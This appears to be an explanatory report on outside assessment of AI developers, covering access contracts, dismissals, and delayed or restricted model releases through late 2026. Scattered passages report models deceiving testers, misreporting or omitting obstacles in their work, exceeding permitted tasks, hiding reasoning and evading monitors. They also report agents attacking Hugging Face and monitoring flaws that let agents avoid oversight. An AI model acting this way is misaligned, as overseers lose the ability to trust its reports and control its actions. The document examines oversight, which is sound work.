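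The study had some features of AAL-2, such as wide access to internal data and interviews. However, it covered only one question rather than the company's risks as a whole, and METR depended on Anthropic's staff to collect much of the data. METR would have had difficulty detecting deliberate deception, although nothing suggests that Anthropic attempted it.

### Anthropic's threshold

METR published the study on November 5. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that by her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

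The order of these events does not show that METR's report led to the announcement. Anthropic had its own measurements, and McCandlish had already said on November 5 that the company would soon publish an analysis of where it stood against its policy.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. It activated the policy's conditional promises to delay, but these require a delay only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It also triggered the duty to get an outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. Declaring a threshold met based on a forecast is a strict reading, but it is also a fairly small burden when the company may carry on much as before.

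### Short visits to OpenAI

After AI agents in one of OpenAI's own tests attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research examine its internal records of the incident. They initially spent two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) There were so many records that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they rated the agents' judgement and reliability as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers later wrote that the agents often left out key details or were overconfident.

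The investigators called their six days of work brief. It still informed the public about the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, as NPR reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The investigators learned a good deal about one incident, but when a company's agents produce more records than people can read, what a short visit uncovers depends a lot on luck.

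METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They worked at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 and could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers on site, and their work devices never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

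OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise covering part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and had also found several new vulnerabilities.

Companies worry that outside evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times. An assessor's own security can also fail. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Supervised visits and company-owned computers address both risks without weakening the assessment much. A ban on revealing that the company has redacted something adds little security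 and makes it much harder for readers to tell how much is missing.

### The pledge of employee-like access

On September 12, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic chose Accenture for its programme. METR's study of research at Anthropic was separate and had begun earlier, so it does not fulfil Anthropic's pledge.

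OpenAI's contracts show how such a pledge can shrink when a company has to write down the terms. On November 16 it announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research lab that evaluates AI models) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside them). Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
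| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview and can withhold information for security, commercial or technical reasons |
| METR | Look for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | The first phase covers only that run, within agreed access |
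| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and staff in advance, and Transluce may not publish results on models kept inside the company |
| Goodfire | Monitor training and help correct unwanted behaviour by analysing models' internals | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027. Neither could have finished by early December.

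The assessors have far less freedom than an employee studying the same questions would. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, although OpenAI's announcement promises the others some contact with researchers. She said that interviews help assessors find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

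OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

Both descriptions can be accurate. METR may set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and it has much more access than an ordinary user, including saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring records. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed in October. METR had also written that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions.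 The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised.

The contracts also leave out the check most relevant to a commitment device. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This fits OpenAI's earlier definition of third-party assessments, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), as evaluations of models that confirm or add evidence to the company's claims about capabilities and safeguards. An assessor could do this well while the company quietly ignored a step in its own release procedure. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest to checking for this, because it would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

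According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the contracts also support its commitments under the White House Accord. They may well do so, since the accord calls only for an outside check that a company's controls work as intended. Altman's pledge of employee-like access is harder to keep, and Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not the pledge.

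### What Apollo may publish

Apollo's contract has the clearest protections against a company that dislikes the result. Apollo will test four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting its intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Evidence could contradict each of these. One confirmed attempt at subversion inside the company, for example, would disprove the third.

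OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information supports a conclusion, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer's monitoring review and better than OpenAI's position in 2025. OpenAI reported then, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that outside testers needed its approval to publish pre-release results and that it had the final say on the text of its system cards.

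Conversations with staff are subject to a tighter rule. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumours, and the right to report a refusal makes stonewalling visible. But Apollo may need logs to establish the fact independently, and OpenAI can withhold those for security reasons.

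### Three dismissals

While OpenAI was negotiating with assessors, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It confirmed the dismissals on October 1. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing company secrets and called the official reason a pretext. Korbak wrote that he was told, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said that OpenAI had dismissed her for a different reason, accessing an executive's email. She said she still had the access from earlier work because she had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

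OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, in a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once and that the violations were not limited to work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

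Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The two sides agree that contact with an assessor played some part, but disagree on whether it broke the rules. OpenAI's first statement said that the violations included work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models, as AFP reported in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but METR received one of the November contracts.

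The dismissals could make assessments worse even if OpenAI was justified. Much of what an assessor learns comes from employees who volunteer a detail or suggest where to look. An employee who has seen three colleagues dismissed, and does not know exactly what they did wrong, may tell assessors less. The three warned that this was already happening among their former colleagues.

OpenAI's list of approved staff gives the people on it some assurance that they may speak, which Korbak might have valued. It also discourages everyone else from speaking, including employees who know about a problem that management would prefer to keep quiet. A written rule on what any employee may tell an assessor would give the same assurance to all staff, not only those the company has picked.

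### Money and capacity

METR relies on donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It takes no payment for its assessments, so unlike an ordinary auditor, it does not have to fear losing a fee. But AI companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for its evaluations, research and engineering, and access can work as a form of payment. Donors have interests too, and an assessor that relies on donations needs to watch where they come from now that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares.

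METR's record offers some evidence that it will criticize companies even though it depends on them for access. It rejected part of the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report, and three months later Anthropic gave it access to far more data instead of punishing the criticism by withdrawing access. However, none of METR's findings stopped a release, so the record doesn't show how a company would respond to a finding that could stop one. The public also can't see anything METR chose to leave out.

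Commercial assessors have other ties. Accenture at least has many other clients, but Goodfire's position is more awkward. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. The refusal is evidence of its independence, but an assessor that could sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's new role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues would require assessors to disclose financial relationships and to wait for a set period before moving between auditing and industry.

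AI companies tend to use the same few outside assessors. In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as well as with the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. METR has also worked with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR could end up advising a regulator about evidence it had produced. A gap in its methods could also affect what the public knows about several companies at once.

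Embedded work will take more of these people's time. The summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring took two researchers three weeks. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, their assessment will take about 17 times as much labour. Putting a team of that size in each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would require 36 people, and those same companies pay very high salaries for the skills needed.

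## Releases that were delayed, restricted or went ahead

A promise about dangerous models matters only if it changes what a company releases. Since 2022, developers have held back or restricted several models and released others before completing a step they had promised. Developers made most of these decisions themselves. The main exceptions date from June 2026, when the US government intervened.

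| Release | Relevant promise | Who raised the problem | Who decided | Outsider's role | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, 2022 | Approval by a joint OpenAI and Microsoft board | A former OpenAI employee, afterwards | Microsoft | The board should have approved first | Tests on users in India went ahead |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Thorough safety tests | OpenAI employees | OpenAI | None reported | Release after about a week of tests |
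| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A published safety report | Outside critics | Google | Criticism | Report about three weeks late |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stronger safeguards past a danger threshold | Anthropic, and Apollo Research on an early version | Anthropic | Advice | Release with the safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No unilateral promise since February | Anthropic | Anthropic | White House pressure against wider access | Access for selected partners only |
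| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None at issue | Researchers at Amazon | Commerce Department | Legal order | Both models offline within days of launch |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | None at issue | White House | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Approval of each customer | Limited first release |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Safeguards for a "Critical" model | OpenAI | OpenAI | Short tests | Phased release |
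| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's own alignment standard | OpenAI researchers | OpenAI | None reported | Shelved, with a successor seven weeks later |

### OpenAI's Astra models

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model even inside the company, so OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported. On September 3, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Businesses got it first so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems, according to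 Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

This is roughly how an if-then commitment should work. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra had met the trigger, added protections and then released it. But OpenAI also judged whether the protections were good enough, and its evidence was mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned and harder to misuse than its predecessor. It also reports that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. An assessor with the final say might have asked for more time than the four days SecureBio got.

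OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on September 28 that it would not. Its own researchers raised the concerns that led to the decision, according to AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

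In this case, a company dropped a planned launch because of its own tests, and no outsider forced it to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company's advisory group and the nonprofit board's safety committee may oversee the process, but the document describes no role for outside assessors.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, a delay of about two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But it more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6.1,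 or whether OpenAI held both to the same standard.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the same system card. The company's caution in September therefore only briefly delayed its progress towards releasing more capable models. A short delay may have been right if the faults were fixable, but the case is little evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a long one.

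### Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had passed a danger threshold. It had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard earlier that month, so the release met a less demanding standard than the one Anthropic had previously promised.

Apollo Research, an outside assessor, had advised against releasing an early version of the same model, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often in tests. Anthropic continued training the model and released a later version after concluding that it had largely fixed the problem. It published Apollo's advice in the model's system card. Apollo's objection may have influenced the further work, but Anthropic had its own evidence of the fault and decided for itself when the model was ready.

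Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer case of restraint. When Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, it gave access only to a small group that included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA. It reasoned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a public release would endanger critical infrastructure, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). Dario Amodei later wrote, in a reply reproduced by Mowshowitz, that Anthropic had models of this class from February but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards. He thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

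Anthropic restricted Mythos about six weeks after it dropped its unilateral promise to hold back dangerous models. The case shows that a company may hold a model back without being bound to, perhaps because its leaders care about the harm or expect a disaster to be bad for business. This makes it harder to tell whether a promise had any effect in other cases, since the company might have held the model back anyway.

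The benefit of waiting also depended on rivals. Digital Today reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-stage simulated break-in without help in two of ten attempts. OpenAI had released that model to the public while Mythos was still restricted. Companies with access to Mythos had some time to repair their systems first, but Anthropic could not decide how long they had.

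### When the government intervened

According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the White House cited both security and computing capacity in opposing Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120.

On June 12, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using them. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by using Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic objected that other capable models could have provided the same help.

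This is the closest any outsider has come to vetoing a release, although the models were already public. The Commerce Department used an export control letter to require a licence before foreign nationals could access the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that expressly disclaimed any intent to create a mandatory licensing system for AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented and questions whether it is legal.

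The order had a severe consequence and took effect the same day, which no auditor's report has achieved. But it lacked most other features of a good rule. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic could not know what test its models had failed or what would count as a fix. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Outsiders could not tell whether officials had changed their minds because of better safeguards, a second look at the evidence or bargaining.

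The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Compliance was formally voluntary, but a request is hard to refuse when the same government has just forced a rival to take its models offline. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported that Altman said publicly that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked the government picking the customers.

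His complaint has some merit. An official who can choose a company's customers can reward friends and punish critics, and the government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. These episodes show that a government can stop a release quickly, but not that it would do so consistently, or for dangers that worry security officials less than hacking does.

### Releases that skipped a promised step

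Three older cases show a promised approval, test and report giving way to a launch.

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing on some users in India without waiting for the board's approval. When a former OpenAI employee described this to the New York Times in 2024, Microsoft first disputed the account, then confirmed it and said the board had later approved the tests. Despite its formal authority, the board had no practical means of stopping Microsoft from going ahead.

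In 2023, OpenAI told the White House that it would test new models carefully. In 2024, employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Both accounts could be true, because the promise had not specified how long the tests should take.

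Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, despite having promised such reports for major models. Google said the first version was experimental. According to the report, the model had improved enough at cyberattacks to pass Google's early warning threshold, and Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level itself (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*).

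None of these lapses is known to have caused a disaster, and each company's promise was vague enough to allow an excuse. Microsoft could describe its release as a small test, OpenAI could call a week of testing sufficient, and Google could label a widely used model experimental. These excuses would have been harder to make if the promises had defined "release" and set a minimum testing time.

### Government testing before release

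Government testers can see models early without depending on developers' fees, but in the United States and Britain they still depend on developers' permission.

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 all five leading American developers had agreed to give it access to their models before release, and it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements are voluntary, and no law makes CAISI permanent. June's executive order invites developers to share their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

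CAISI's best-documented success led to a repair but did not delay a release. In 2025 it found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Its experts could take control of the agent's session about half the time by combining these vulnerabilities with an attack on the AI itself, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI had early access, but did this part of its testing on the released product.

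Much of this work is no longer public. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported. A tester in that position doesn't depend on developers for money but is still exposed to political pressure, since a president might want a model released quickly or a critic's model delayed.

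A 2025 report by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the safeguards of every system it had tested could be bypassed, although finding a general method now took hours instead of minutes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that the report is not meant to make policy recommendations. AISI can therefore find a serious weakness in a model without anyone treating the weakness as a reason to withhold the model. None of the tested models could have met a rule requiring unbreakable safeguards.

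AISI's access is also uncertain. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. But OpenAI did let AISI test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release.

For that test, AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and it expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once in little more than five hours and for about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI published the result two weeks after the launch. OpenAI said that the public version has stronger safeguards and that users need extra vetting for wider access,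 according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

The result doesn't prove that the release was a mistake. AISI tested the model without its cyber safeguards, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But companies that might have wanted to strengthen their networks learned of the result only after the model was on sale.

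### Whether an assessor has ever stopped a release

As of early December 2026, no outside assessor's objection is publicly known to have stopped a release on its own. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 comes closest, but it concerned an unfinished version that Anthropic later changed. The Amazon researchers' finding led to a shutdown only because the Commerce Department acted on it.

This absence is good evidence that assessors have no formal power to block a release, since company policies and the published terms of assessors' contracts don't give them a veto either. It is much weaker evidence that they lack influence, because a company that drops a model after a private warning can present the decision as its own or never mention the model. Confidentiality terms make such cases even harder to detect. For example, if Transluce's findings persuaded OpenAI to cancel a release, Transluce's contract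 would forbid it to publish them.

The cases that become public are a poor guide to how often companies hold models back, because developers have reason to announce a delay when it makes them look responsible. News that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved came a day before AI executives met President Trump and OpenAI held its annual developer conference. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in August, when OpenAI slowed its work and Anthropic insisted that it did not need to. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI's concerns were false.

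A company's motives are hard to separate even when the facts are clear. In March 2026, OpenAI shelved an erotic version of its chatbot after employees and investors raised concerns about emotional dependence and children's exposure. According to Business Today (2026), it was also refocusing on its main products at the time. Amodei acknowledges that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of the costly steps he lists, including the delay of Mythos. The best evidence of sincerity would be a long and expensive delay that brought no praise, legal protection or commercial advantage, but a company has little reason to publicize such a delay.

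Successful deterrence is harder still to observe. Suppose a strict assessor leads a developer to abandon two of ten planned models before outside testing and then clears the other eight, while a lenient assessor clears all ten. Both have approved every model they tested, but only the strict assessor has kept any off the market. A confidential government register could reveal part of the difference if developers had to enter each planned release before testing began and later record the assessor's first verdict and what happened to the model.
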